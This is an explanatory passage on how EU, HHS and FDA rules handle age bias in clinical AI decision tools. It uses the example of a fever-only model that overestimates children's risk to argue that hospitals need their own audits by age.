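According to an AuntMinnieEurope report, medical devices that count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act will face requirements on data, accuracy, risk management, human oversight and monitoring after sale. The Act does not specify an age audit or require hospitals to audit every system by sex, but the report suggests that hospitals could use subgroup monitoring to check whether a system still suits their own patients.

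In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in federally funded healthcare. From May 2025, the rule required hospitals and other providers to make reasonable efforts both to identify decision support tools that use age, race, sex, national origin, colour or disability as an input and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

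That duty does not reliably catch age-skewed models. A hospital would not have had to identify the fever-only model, which overestimated children's risk tenfold, because it does not use age as an input. The hospital would have had to identify the version that uses age, although its predictions were nearly right. The rule's general ban on discrimination through such tools covered both models, but a hospital would still need an audit by age to discover the fever-only model's error.

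In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance for device makers on software that uses AI. It recommended that companies report a device's performance for subgroups of patients, including age groups, when they apply to sell it. The draft sets out the agency's thinking and does not bind companies. Even a complete report would cover only the maker's test patients, so a geriatric ward or a children's hospital would still need to count the errors among its own patients.
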